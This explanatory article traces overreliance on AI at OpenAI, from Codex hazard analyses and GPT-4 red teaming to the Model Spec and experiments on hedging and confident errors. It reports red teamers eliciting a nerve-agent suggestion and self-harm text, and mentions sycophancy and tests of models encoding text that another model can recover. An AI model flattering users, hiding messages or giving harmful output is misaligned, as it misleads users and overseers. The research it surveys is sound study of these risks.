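# Overreliance as an AI hazard category at OpenAI, from GPT-4 red teaming to the Model Spec

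## What does overreliance mean, and which documents record it?

Overreliance on artificial intelligence means trusting or depending on a system more than its reliability warrants, so that errors go unnoticed or the user's own abilities decline. OpenAI listed it among the risks of its language model GPT-4 in March 2023. Psychologists and engineers had already studied overreliance for decades in pilots and other people who work with automated equipment.

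A medical case report, *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes what overreliance can look like. After reading about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride), a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history decided to remove chloride from his diet. He consulted ChatGPT, read there that bromide could replace chloride, bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. He then came to an emergency department worried that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the hospital put him on an involuntary psychiatric hold. He had bromism, or bromide poisoning. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, where the normal range ends at 7.3. He recovered over three weeks in hospital.

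The doctors never saw the chat log, so the exact answer the man got is unknown. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the reply included bromide and a remark that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. The doctors suspect that the man had read about some other use, such as cleaning. If so, the answer may have been correct for cleaning but badly wrong for eating, and the man, who had studied nutrition in college, applied it to his diet himself. When a reporter asked OpenAI about the case for Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, a spokesperson pointed to the company's service terms.

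### Right and wrong answers, followed or not

In the simplest case a model's answer is either right or wrong, and the user either follows it or does not.

| | The user follows the answer | The user does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is right | Appropriate reliance: the user gets the benefit | Underreliance: the user ignores or rejects help that would have worked |
| The answer is wrong | Overreliance: the error passes | Appropriate self-reliance: the error stops with the user |

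The table classifies actions rather than feelings. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) insist on this distinction in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, a review with one co-author from OpenAI. Trust is a state of mind that influences reliance but doesn't determine it. Someone who distrusts a model may still use its answer because the deadline is in an hour.

Calibrated trust means relying on each answer as much as its reliability warrants, and it can be observed only over many answers. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. A user who follows every answer overrelies ten times and never underrelies, while a user who ignores every answer underrelies 90 times. Neither distinguishes good answers from bad. A user with well-calibrated trust follows most of the 90 correct answers and checks most carefully where the model is weak.

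Making a model more accurate does not reduce the harm from overreliance in proportion, because users may accept more of the errors that remain. The share of answers that do damage is the model's error rate multiplied by the share of wrong answers that users accept. In a made-up example, a model errs 20% of the time and users accept half of its errors, so 10% of its answers do damage. If the error rate falls to 5% but users, trusting the improved model more, accept 90% of its errors, 4.5% of its answers do damage. The error rate has fallen by three quarters, but the share of harmful answers has fallen by only a little more than half. Ibrahim and colleagues expect a similar effect, because a more capable model's mistakes are more convincing and therefore harder to catch.

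The table counts a person as overreliant when a source that is right 99 times in 100 misleads them, even though following it was reasonable. It is also hard to apply to the many questions people ask chatbots that have no agreed right answer, such as those about careers or relationships. For these, Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging by results: a user overrelies if they rely on the model and do not get the outcome they wanted, and underrelies if they go without it and fail when it would have helped them succeed. This makes the concept usable for advice, but it also counts bad luck as overreliance.

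### Automation bias before language models

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, use the term automation bias for the tendency to follow an automated aid even when it is wrong. In a classic experiment described in *Automation*, a late-1990s report to NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka gave 80 undergraduates a simplified flight simulation. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press the correct button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone, which happened 100 times over eight trials. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Skitka told them that the aid could make mistakes and that the map and gauges never did.

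At six of the 100 events, the aid gave no message. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, and students who had never had an aid missed 0.18. Skitka's discussion gives accuracy on these events as 65% with the aid and 97% without it. Missing 2.44 out of six would make the first figure 59%, but the gap is wide either way. At six other events, the aid gave a directive that the map or gauges contradicted. Students followed the wrong directive 3.92 times out of six on average, and nearly a quarter did so every time. Skitka calls the missed events omission errors and the wrongly followed directives commission errors.

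In the same experiment, students with the aid still did better overall than those without it, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68, so removing the aid would have caused more errors than it prevented. They also underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it caught about 81% of events when it caught 94%. They still relied on it, which suggests that more than gullibility was involved and is a good reason to distinguish trust from reliance.

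Skitka then tested remedies on another 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. A second crew member made no difference to either kind of error, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each directive or training people that they must check. Explaining automation bias to the students beforehand reduced commission errors to 2.59 out of six, from 3.84 under ordinary training, but had no effect on omission errors. This result is directly relevant to chatbots, where a reminder to check the answer is the easiest precaution to add.

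The study's error rates are not a reliable estimate for people using language models. The participants were students earning course credit, and no real aircraft depended on them, so they may have been more careless than professionals. But they could check the aid by glancing at a gauge, whereas checking a page of fluent text about an unfamiliar subject takes far more work, and the user may not know where to look. The basic mechanism, in which having an aid makes people check less, does not depend on anything specific to flying.

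### Why testing the model alone is not enough

AI developers usually mean by misuse that somebody sets out to do harm with a model, for example by asking for help with a weapon. With overreliance nobody intends any harm. The user wants a correct answer and the developer wants to supply one. (The older literature can confuse a reader here. As Ibrahim and colleagues recount, a well-known typology of 1997 by Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" for overreliance itself, and "disuse" for underreliance.)

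A tester can find out whether a model will help with a weapon by making the request and reading the reply. A tester would learn much less from the reply about bromide, because the same text that was dangerous for the man in the case report would be harmless to a chemist. Testing outputs measures the model's error rate, which is one of the two numbers in the multiplication above. Measuring the other requires observing what people do with the errors.

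Researchers measure reliance in several ways. The crudest measure is agreement, or how often a person's final answer matches the machine's, which cannot separate people who relied on the machine from people who already thought the same. A better method is to have participants answer before they see the advice, then count how often they switch to the machine's answer. For numerical estimates, researchers use the "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves towards the machine's figure, as a fraction of the gap between that figure and their first guess. Someone who first guesses 100, sees advice of 200 and settles on 150 has moved halfway, for a weight of 0.5. To measure overreliance specifically, researchers have to know which pieces of advice were wrong, and they often plant the wrong advice themselves.

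All this works best when the advice is a single label or number. A conversation with a chatbot may run to twenty turns and include answers that are only partly right, and the model may shape how the user frames the question well before there is anything to accept or reject. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore want researchers to track whether users click on sources or otherwise verify answers, how much of a draft they keep, and what happens to the users days or weeks later.

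They concede that evidence of harm outside the laboratory consists largely of isolated cases, and attribute this partly to the lack of good measures. Such thin evidence doesn't prove that overreliance is either safe or dangerous. They also used three language models to sort 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found that overreliance made up a steady share of incidents over the past decade. However, that count covers AI of every kind and includes only incidents that people reported.

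### Terms for what the model does

The way a model answers can make overreliance more or less likely, and several terms for this recur in OpenAI's documents. A hallucination is false or unsupported content that a model presents as fact. Calibration is the match between the confidence a model expresses and how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is correct on about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. (Calibrated trust describes the user's trust in the model.) Hedging is wording that signals doubt or limits, such as "I'm not sure". Abstention is declining to answer instead of guessing. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

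People tend to read a statement with no hedge as a confident one, so an unhedged hallucination looks like knowledge. A sycophantic answer confirms what the user already believed, which removes a reason to check it. Ibrahim and colleagues trace part of the problem to training, in which developers adjust models according to human ratings. Raters often prefer the confident-sounding answer whether or not it is correct.

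### System cards, usage policies and the Model Spec

OpenAI has written about these matters in three kinds of document, and they do different jobs.

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its risks, tests and safeguards. It places no obligations on the model's users. Each card covers a particular release, so reading them in order shows what OpenAI chose to test and disclose as its models changed.

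The usage policies are OpenAI's rules on what developers and users may do with its models. Developers here are the people and companies that build products on those models through OpenAI's programming interface, or API. The policies are addressed to people, who must still follow them when the model improves. Since the policies are not tied to a single model, OpenAI can change them between releases.

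The Model Spec, first published in May 2024, is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI explains that it trains and evaluates models against the Spec but writes it mainly for employees, developers, users and policymakers who want to know what the company intends. The Spec usually describes behavior up to three months ahead of what the models do, and OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully match it.

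The Model Spec governs the model's conduct, and so limits what other people can make the model do. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries and trains models to respect them, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work subject to both. Some rules are hard, meaning that no developer or user can override them, and others are defaults. OpenAI treats truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that only an explicit instruction can override, whereas tone and style can shift with the context. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the latest version with its predecessor in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found this order of authority essentially unchanged.

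The Spec also changes often, with at least five updates in under fourteen months. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record updates in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced another on October 29, 2026.

The documents serve different purposes, so a topic can disappear from one and appear in another. If OpenAI stops warning about overreliance in its system cards, it may have dropped the concern, or it may have turned the warning into an instruction to the model or a duty for developers. The documents are also not equally good evidence. A test result in a system card describes what a model did. The Model Spec states what OpenAI wants, and the usage policies state what it asks of others, but neither shows that anyone's behaviour changed.

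### Three strands

OpenAI's 2023 definition of overreliance combines three strands, which are best followed separately because their later histories differ. The first is error that a user does not notice, as with the bromide. The second is weak oversight, where people who should be checking a system stop looking, as Skitka's students did when their aid gave no alert, or where an organisation cuts back on review because the system usually works. The third is dependence, including loss of skill. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish "overdependence", a settled pattern of letting the machine do what one could do oneself, from overreliance in the narrow sense, which is a failure of judgement on a particular occasion. Either can occur without the other. A student who has a model write every essay may never receive a wrong sentence and still not learn to write. If every answer was right and the student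 followed it, the two-by-two table would class this as appropriate reliance and would not show the lost learning.

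## Did GPT-4's red teamers discover overreliance?

GPT-4's red teamers probably did not discover overreliance. They were outside experts whom OpenAI recruited in 2022 to attack the model in search of flaws before its release. OpenAI's own researchers had called over-reliance a key risk of an earlier model in July 2021, more than a year before the recruiting began. The red teamers could only have added to an existing idea, and little published evidence shows what they added. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* lists twelve risks that the company explored, with overreliance last, and then describes the experts' work, so a reader could easily assume that the experts found all twelve.

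### Two earlier papers about code

The earlier model was Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI trained further on public code to write programs from English descriptions. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) analysed its hazards under seven headings, starting with over-reliance. They warned that Codex may suggest code that looks right but doesn't do what the user intended. They thought beginners were particularly exposed, and concluded that safe use requires human oversight and vigilance.

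In one example, Codex had to write a function that takes four numbers, x, y, z and w, adds 3 to y, subtracts 4 from both x and w, and returns the product of all four. Codex's function calculates y plus 3 and x minus 4, ignores both results, and returns z times w. Given 5, 1, 2 and 6, it returns 12 instead of 16. The error is easy to miss because the function runs without an error message and 12 looks plausible. In a separate test with chains of simple text edits, each added step cut Codex's success rate by a factor of two to three.

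A programmer could catch the error by reading four lines of code, but Chen and colleagues did not test whether programmers would. They wrote that it is easy to remind users of a model's limits in the documentation, but only experiments could show how to keep users vigilant across different levels of experience, interfaces and tasks. They also thought that automation bias might become harder to guard against as models improved. OpenAI made nearly the same prediction about GPT-4 twenty months later, when it wrote that overreliance "likely increases with model capability and reach".

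In July 2022, Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues published the method behind the Codex analysis in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*. Hazard analysis comes from safety-critical engineering. Analysts list what could go wrong, then grade each hazard by severity, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor), and by likelihood, from A (frequent) to E (improbable). For example, Khlaaf and colleagues gave a 2B to the hazard that Codex will add more bugs to code that already has some. Under their scheme, a 2B is unacceptable, and operations must stop until somebody fixes the problem. They estimated that controls such as automatic code checks would reduce the rating to 2C, which senior managers may accept or reject.

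Overreliance is on their list of pressing hazards, but it is not among the few whose grades they published. They describe developers who trust the model too much with important material, such as documentation or comments, and so miss safety details they would have noticed doing the work by hand. They informally called this "falling asleep at the wheel". They suggested marking generated code on the screen, and adding a delay between requests so that people would review each response.

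By July 2022, OpenAI's researchers had described two of the three strands in the GPT-4 card's definition of overreliance, and part of the third. Their warning about code that looks right but isn't corresponds to unnoticed errors, and their warning about falling asleep at the wheel corresponds to weak oversight. On the third strand, loss of skills, Khlaaf and colleagues noted only that misleading suggestions could harm novice programmers' learning. They did not mention that correct suggestions might too.

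They also applied the idea beyond code. They defined four kinds of harm for language models in general, and one of them, "causing consequential error", covers people and institutions that misjudge something because of a model's output, with medical and political decisions among the examples. They left out errors that hurt nobody, such as a wrong answer about who a celebrity is dating.

Red teaming comes late in the same framework. In the printed examples, the analysts first name a hazard and choose controls for it, and a red team then helps check whether the controls work.

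### Who tested GPT-4, and for how long

OpenAI began recruiting red teamers in August 2022, the month GPT-4 finished training. It engaged more than 50 experts and thanks 41 testers by name. Their fields included chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, economics, law, education, healthcare and human-computer interaction. Researchers in human-computer interaction study how people use and trust machines, so a tester from that field would probably have already known about automation bias.

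OpenAI red-teamed GPT-4 in rounds. It guessed which areas carried the most risk, had the experts probe them, then revised the guess and added safeguards before the next round. The experts tested early versions of the model with few safeguards as well as later ones with more. OpenAI chose the areas partly from risks that other researchers had already described. It cites two works for these risks, and one of them, the hazard analysis by Khlaaf and colleagues, already listed overreliance.

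Some of the same people worked on the Codex paper, the hazard framework and the GPT-4 system card. Pamela Mishkin co-wrote the Codex paper, was one of the framework's two primary authors, and then led GPT-4's overreliance evaluations. A different person, Lama Ahmad, led the expert red teaming. Heidy Khlaaf, the framework's other primary author, commented on drafts of the system card. With these people involved, the card would very likely have included overreliance even if no tester had mentioned it.

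Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of the testers for *OpenAI’s red team*, a Financial Times article. They had each spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model over several months, and OpenAI paid most of them about $100 an hour. If 50 people each worked within that range, the exercise took between 500 and 2,000 hours in total. Testers could find many bad answers in that time, but they could not observe how a year of daily use affects a user's judgement or skills.

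OpenAI acknowledges that its choice of testers introduced biases. The testers tended to have advanced degrees or industry experience, and typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries. OpenAI adds that its way of finding them probably favoured the risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind. Academics had been writing about overreliance for decades, so someone in the group was more likely to raise it. But the group included few of the users most at risk, such as beginners and people asking about a subject they don't know, who are more likely than experts to accept a wrong answer.

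### What the testers said in public

Several testers noticed errors. Roya Pakzad, who researches technology and human rights, tested GPT-4 in English and Farsi, mainly for gender, racial and religious bias. She told Murgia that the model made up names, numbers and events more often in Farsi. This matters for reliance because someone who learned how far to trust the model by using it in English would trust it too much in Farsi. But Pakzad was describing GPT-4's behavior, and the article doesn't report whether Farsi speakers believed what the model made up.

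Later research on the same problem has also focused on the model. In *PerHalluEval*, Hosseini, Hosseini and colleagues built a test of hallucination in Persian (Farsi), and they regard hallucination as a persistent problem, particularly in languages with relatively little data. They selected the most believable fabrications for the test using the probabilities that a model gave to its own words, which don't directly measure what Persian readers believe.

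Anna Mills, who teaches English at a community college, tested GPT-4 for learning loss. She is the tester closest to the third strand, but Murgia's article gives her topic without reporting any findings. A teacher can confirm in an afternoon that a model will write a student's essay, but she would need students, a comparison group and probably a whole term to show that the student learns less as a result.

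José Hernández-Orallo was also a natural person to ask about reliance, because he works on evaluating AI and measuring its accuracy, but he talked to Murgia about what might happen if a model gained access to the internet. He and Lexin Zhou, a junior colleague who was also a tester, later co-wrote a 2024 study in Nature that presented model errors to people.

Two other testers talked about how people would behave. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, worried about plug-ins, which let ChatGPT book and order things through other companies' services. He told Murgia that they risked a world in which humans were "out of the loop", which is a forecast of the weak-oversight strand. Sara Kingsley, a labour economist, wanted developers to advertise the risks clearly, "like a nutrition label". Her proposal assumes that people act on labels, but the word "Verify" made no difference to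 Skitka's students.

None of the testers Murgia quotes describes an ordinary user accepting a wrong answer. This is hardly surprising, since their job was to provoke the model into misbehaving, and overreliance can occur without provocation. According to a photo caption in the University of Rochester's *GPT-4 Is Here* (2023), OpenAI paid red-teamers such as Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the university, to try to make the platform "do something bad". White got GPT-4 to suggest a new nerve agent.

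Some testers were dissatisfied with the exercise. In Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, “red team” member says*, Aviv Ovadya of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that this kind of testing needs to go further. Heather Frase of Georgetown University, who had tested whether GPT-4 could help criminals, told Murgia that "things behave differently once they're actually in use". She proposed a public ledger of incidents involving language models. Such a ledger would be better than red teaming for finding cases like the bromide poisoning.

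### What OpenAI credited to the testers

OpenAI doesn't credit the testers with anything in the card's section on overreliance. The section's only outside reference is to a literature review on the subject that Passi and Vorvoreanu wrote for Microsoft in June 2022. OpenAI also cites "early studies" of its own to support the point that a model's hedging may itself lead users to trust it too much, but it doesn't describe who took part in them or what they measured. Red-team testers may have contributed to those studies, but learning how users respond to cautious wording requires studying users, which adversarial testing doesn't do.

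Other parts of the card report much more. OpenAI writes that deliberate probing got an early version of GPT-4 to produce text encouraging self-harm and material useful for planning attacks. It also reports recruited forecasters' predictions about the risk that GPT-4 would speed up competition between AI companies. A comparable entry for overreliance would have reported how many people believed how many false answers.

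One sentence elsewhere in the card connects the experts with overreliance. OpenAI writes that evaluations with experts helped it decide which automatic tests to build and showed which mitigations worked best. It used these observations to retrain the model, improve its internal safety systems, and improve users' experience, for example "to reduce risk of overreliance". The testers may well have influenced the remedies, but OpenAI gives no example, and the sentence is about treating a risk that the company had already identified.

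The omission from the card is weak evidence on its own, because OpenAI does not reproduce the testers' reports there, and some of the human-computer interaction specialists may have written at length about users' trust. The dates are stronger evidence that the testers did not discover overreliance. OpenAI's researchers had already published two papers that mentioned it before the first expert tried GPT-4. At most, the testers showed that the hazard also applied to a new model, by finding the convincing errors that make overreliance dangerous.

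### Why a red team was unlikely to find it

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), which Mishkin also co-wrote, dates the start of the company's external red teaming to the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. It adds in a footnote that earlier risk assessments of GPT-3 and Codex laid the groundwork. This fits the order of events above, in which the hazard analysis came before the outside testing.

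Ahmad and colleagues give four purposes for external red teaming, the first of which is finding new risks, and they report real discoveries. People testing GPT-4o, a later model that can speak, found that it sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's own voice. People testing GPT-4 found that it could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, which turns data into strings of ordinary characters. OpenAI then studied whether one model could encrypt or compress a text so that another could recover it. Ahmad and colleagues do not mention overreliance as a discovery. The domains they name as OpenAI's priorities for GPT-4 are the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and autonomous and power-seeking behaviour.

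OpenAI's staff generally make the first decisions about what to test, since they know the model and have seen its early results. The outside experts then sharpen or widen the areas. Ahmad and colleagues print an illustrative list of areas with questions for each, and although none of the areas is overreliance, parts of it turn up under other headings:

| Area | What testers should ask | Strand it touches |
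|---|---|---|
| Medicine; law | Have answers become more over-confident? Does the model invent more, particularly citations? | Errors that users do not notice |
| Natural sciences | What risks do the model's limits pose if people rely on it in high-stakes contexts? | Errors that users do not notice; weak oversight |
| Persuasiveness | Is the model more capable of forming emotional attachments, or more willing to? Does it more readily give sensitive personal advice? | Dependence |

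A tester can answer the questions about medicine and law with a transcript and a reference library, because over-confidence is visible in the transcript and the tester can look up citations to see whether they are invented. The question about the natural sciences also requires the tester to imagine a user. For emotional attachment, a transcript can show affectionate language from the model, but a paid expert with 40 hours is poorly placed to find out whether a lonely person comes to depend on that language. None of the questions is about loss of skill.

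The reporting format also favors harms that are visible in the model's reply. Testers usually submit a prompt and reply, or a whole conversation, with a category, a risk rating and notes on how they arrived at it. This works well for a reply that is harmful in itself, such as a recipe for a nerve agent. If the concern is that a tired nurse will act on a plausible reply, the tester can only guess in the notes at what the nurse would do.

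Ahmad and colleagues also mention a limitation that looks a lot like overreliance among the testers. As models improve, people need more knowledge to judge how risky an answer is. A tester who lacks that knowledge will miss a convincing error for the same reason any other user would, so the error won't appear in the report. This is another reason not to treat a lack of reported errors as evidence that overreliance is low.

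OpenAI would have needed an experiment on ordinary users, like Skitka's with the flight simulation, to discover overreliance the way testers discovered the imitated voices. Ahmad evidently saw this gap, since earlier in 2024 she had co-written a paper with Lujain Ibrahim, the lead author of the 2025 review on overreliance, that called for evaluations of how people interact with models.

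## Do experiments support the system card's claims?

Experiments support the GPT-4 system card's warning that people miss convincing errors. They give little support to its suggestion that hedging can make users trust a model too much, because people usually relied less on hedged answers. OpenAI also predicted in the card that users would pay less attention to hedges over time, but the experimenters generally could not test this because they saw each participant only once.

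### Do people miss confident errors?

*Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, published in Nature in 2024, studied three families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA, and BLOOM, an open model from the scientific community. José Hernández-Orallo and Lexin Zhou, who had both tested GPT-4 for OpenAI, wrote it with four colleagues. According to Universitat Politècnica de València's news release about the study, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, recent models were much more likely to answer wrongly than to decline a task they were unsure of. Unlike people, the models did not decline more often as questions got harder.

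In this way, a model can become both more accurate and less reliable. In a made-up example, an old model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, declines 30 and gets 10 wrong. Its successor answers 80 correctly, declines 2 and gets 18 wrong. The successor is more useful, but its users have 18 errors to catch instead of 10, and these are harder to notice than refusals because a wrong answer looks much like a right one.

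The models did worse on tasks that people consider hard, but they also failed on some easy ones, and the newest models had improved mainly on the hard ones. A user who checks only the difficult answers will therefore miss some errors. Zhou and colleagues also found that human checkers could tell which tasks were hard but often marked wrong answers to those tasks as correct, even though "I'm not sure" was an option. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with AI advice were less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and accuracy earned a reward.

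The evidence on newer models is weaker. In separate notes, Zhou and colleagues describe dozens of examples of the same faults in o1-mini, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, all from 2024. They call the examples anecdotal, and a collection of failures cannot show how often the models fail. The collection also does not include human checkers, so it doesn't show whether people would have caught these errors.

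Developers may still have good reason not to sell models that often decline to answer. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) found that most leading models rarely refused to answer, and attributed this to a gap between estimating how often answers are wrong and identifying which ones are. In its example, a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time could cut its error rate to 5% only by withholding more than half of its correct answers.

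Users are even worse than models at telling which answers are wrong. For *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues ran experiments with 301 people in the United States. In the first, 122 of them each read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. The questions were either trivia or multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark that ranges from high-school to professional level. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

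The participants' score, known as the area under the curve (AUC), measures how often they rated a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. The participants scored between 0.59 and 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities, which participants never saw, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The models' explanations had left out most of the available information about which answers were doubtful.

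In the multiple-choice tests, participants also gave their own answer, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Longer explanations made people more confident without improving their judgement. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only an answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure", a difference too small to count as an effect.

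Steyvers and colleagues told participants not to look up the trivia answers, so their experiment shows that people can't spot errors in subjects they don't know just by reading. It didn't test whether people miss errors when they have a search engine and a reason to use it.

### Does hedging reduce reliance or foster it?

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment at Microsoft that is the closest published test of OpenAI's suspicion that hedging can backfire. One co-author, Mihaela Vorvoreanu, had also co-written the literature review that OpenAI cites in the system card.

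Kim and colleagues asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that most laypeople could not answer. Participants could use any resources. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional "AI system A", while the fourth was not told about the system. The researchers had adapted the AI answers from real ones by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and four of the eight were wrong. One group saw the answers without hedges. The other two saw hedges on a random half of the answers, either in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", or impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

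| Group | Final answer matched the system's | Final answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers, no hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI answers, half with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI answers, half with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy. The effects of impersonal hedges were in the same direction but too small to rule out chance. The group without AI did best, which is unsurprising because the AI was wrong half the time.

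The system's wrong answers made people much less accurate. On the four questions it got wrong, people who saw its unhedged answers were right 33.0% of the time, compared with 64.7% for people without the system, a baseline that accounts for those who would have made the mistake anyway. People also did less of their own research when they had the system. Without it, they based their answer partly on their own internet search 92.9% of the time, compared with 19.1% when they saw unhedged AI answers, although many in the latter group said they had read the sources that the system linked to.

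People who saw hedges on some answers did not accept more of the errors that came without a hedge. They should have if hedging made people trust the whole system more, as OpenAI suspected. On questions where the system was wrong and did not hedge, people who saw first-person hedges on other answers were right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% for people who never saw a hedge and 32.8% for people who saw impersonal hedges. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system in future, and neither kind significantly changed how trustworthy they thought it was. One comment does fit OpenAI's account. A participant wrote that if the AI seemed confident, "I assumed he was correct most of the time."

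This is weak evidence against OpenAI's suspicion. The comparison of unhedged errors combines figures from separate exploratory analyses. More importantly, Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so the hedges did not indicate which answers were wrong. If a model usually hedged its wrong answers and not its correct ones, people might trust its unhedged answers more. Much of that trust would be deserved, but it would also make the remaining unhedged errors more dangerous. This experiment could not have detected that effect.

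Hedges also make users less accurate when the system's answer is right. Within the first-person group, a hedge raised accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% on questions the system got wrong, and lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% on questions it got right. At these rates, a first-person hedge helps the user on average only if the answer has more than about a 26% chance of being wrong. Impersonal hedges raised accuracy by 15.2 percentage points on wrong answers and lowered it by 11.7 on right ones, so their threshold is about 43%. The exact thresholds are unreliable because they come from eight questions, but they show why a model that hedges everything would serve its users badly.

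The wording of an answer makes a large difference to whether people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), an earlier study by Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues, found that people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". People understand hedges, but it is difficult to get a model to use them on the answers that need them.

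Steyvers and colleagues examined what would happen if a model's wording matched its confidence. In their second experiment, 179 people saw explanations that opened with low, medium or high confidence, regardless of the model's actual confidence. The researchers then kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal probability. In this subset, people were much better at judging which of the model's answers were likely to be right. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, probably because they knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

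Kim's participants could search the internet themselves, and those in the first-person group did so for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. A hedge is more useful to people who can check the answer than to people who can only guess at another.

### How large is the risk from confident wording?

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, combined the model's errors and the user's reliance into one number:

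overreliance risk = share of confidently worded answers that are wrong × share of confidently worded answers that people rely on

They got the first share by having models answer 7,494 MMLU questions in each language, with examples in the prompt that showed how to express certainty or doubt. Annotators labeled GPT-4o's phrases weak, moderate or strong, and classifiers trained on those labels sorted the phrases from two of Meta's Llama models. For the second share, Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese, who did half the task in English. Participants saw a hard geography question and the opening words of an answer, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the model or look the answer up.

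| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's reliance on confident wording | 66.34% | 54.54% | 61.90% | 78.91% |
| GPT-4o: confident answers that are wrong | 11.26% | 15.97% | 15.42% | 14.85% |
| GPT-4o: overreliance risk | 7.47% | 8.71% | 9.55% | 11.72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B: confident answers that are wrong | 37.98% | 62.68% | 76.79% | 69.64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B: overreliance risk | 25.20% | 34.19% | 47.53% | 54.95% |

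Out of 10,000 confidently worded answers from GPT-4o in English, 1,126 are wrong. If people rely on 66.34% of confident answers, they will rely on about 747 of the wrong ones, or 7.47% of the 10,000. Averaged over the four languages, this risk is nearly 10% for GPT-4o and about 40% for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model.

These percentages apply only to answers with confident wording. GPT-4o used such wording in 42% of its English answers, so people would rely on confidently worded errors in about 3% of all its English answers. That figure leaves out errors with moderate, weak or no markers of confidence. Ordinary users mostly see answers with no markers, because models rarely include them unless a prompt asks for them, and people rely on these plain statements even more than on confidently worded ones.

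The multiplication also assumes that people are as likely to rely on a wrong answer as on a right one. This had to be true in the geography task, where participants saw only the opening words. Steyvers's results suggest that it is roughly true for people who can read the whole answer but don't know the subject, since they scored only a little above chance. It would be a bad assumption for experts. The error rates come from exam questions and the reliance rates from geography trivia, so the product doesn't describe any situation that anyone observed. The models also date from 2024, so the error rates of current models need to be measured separately.

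### Does attention to hedges fade with use?

To test OpenAI's prediction, researchers would have to follow the same users for months and see whether hedges still made them check the model's answers in, say, the tenth week. The median participant in Kim and colleagues' study finished in about 20 minutes, and they acknowledge that people may behave differently with repeated use. There seems to be no longitudinal evidence, so the prediction remains plausible but unproven.

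Rathi's Japanese results offer an indirect clue. GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese than in English, with 59% of its Japanese phrases rated weak compared with about 4% of its English ones. The same bilingual people were also more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. Hedging is routine in Japanese, so a hedge there may signal less doubt. A user who sees "I'm not sure" twenty times a day could also start to discount it. However, a lifetime of speaking a language is different from a few months with a chatbot, and politeness may explain much of the difference between the two languages.

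Records of real conversations suggest that hedges already have little influence on what users say next. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 489,283 pairs of an AI answer and the user's next message, from conversations that people had shared publicly or agreed to contribute between 2023 and 2025. In 368,644 of these pairs, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. A language model classified each reply as accepting the answer, checking it ("Are you sure?") or challenging it ("The notice says Monday"). Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers and carried on after the rest.

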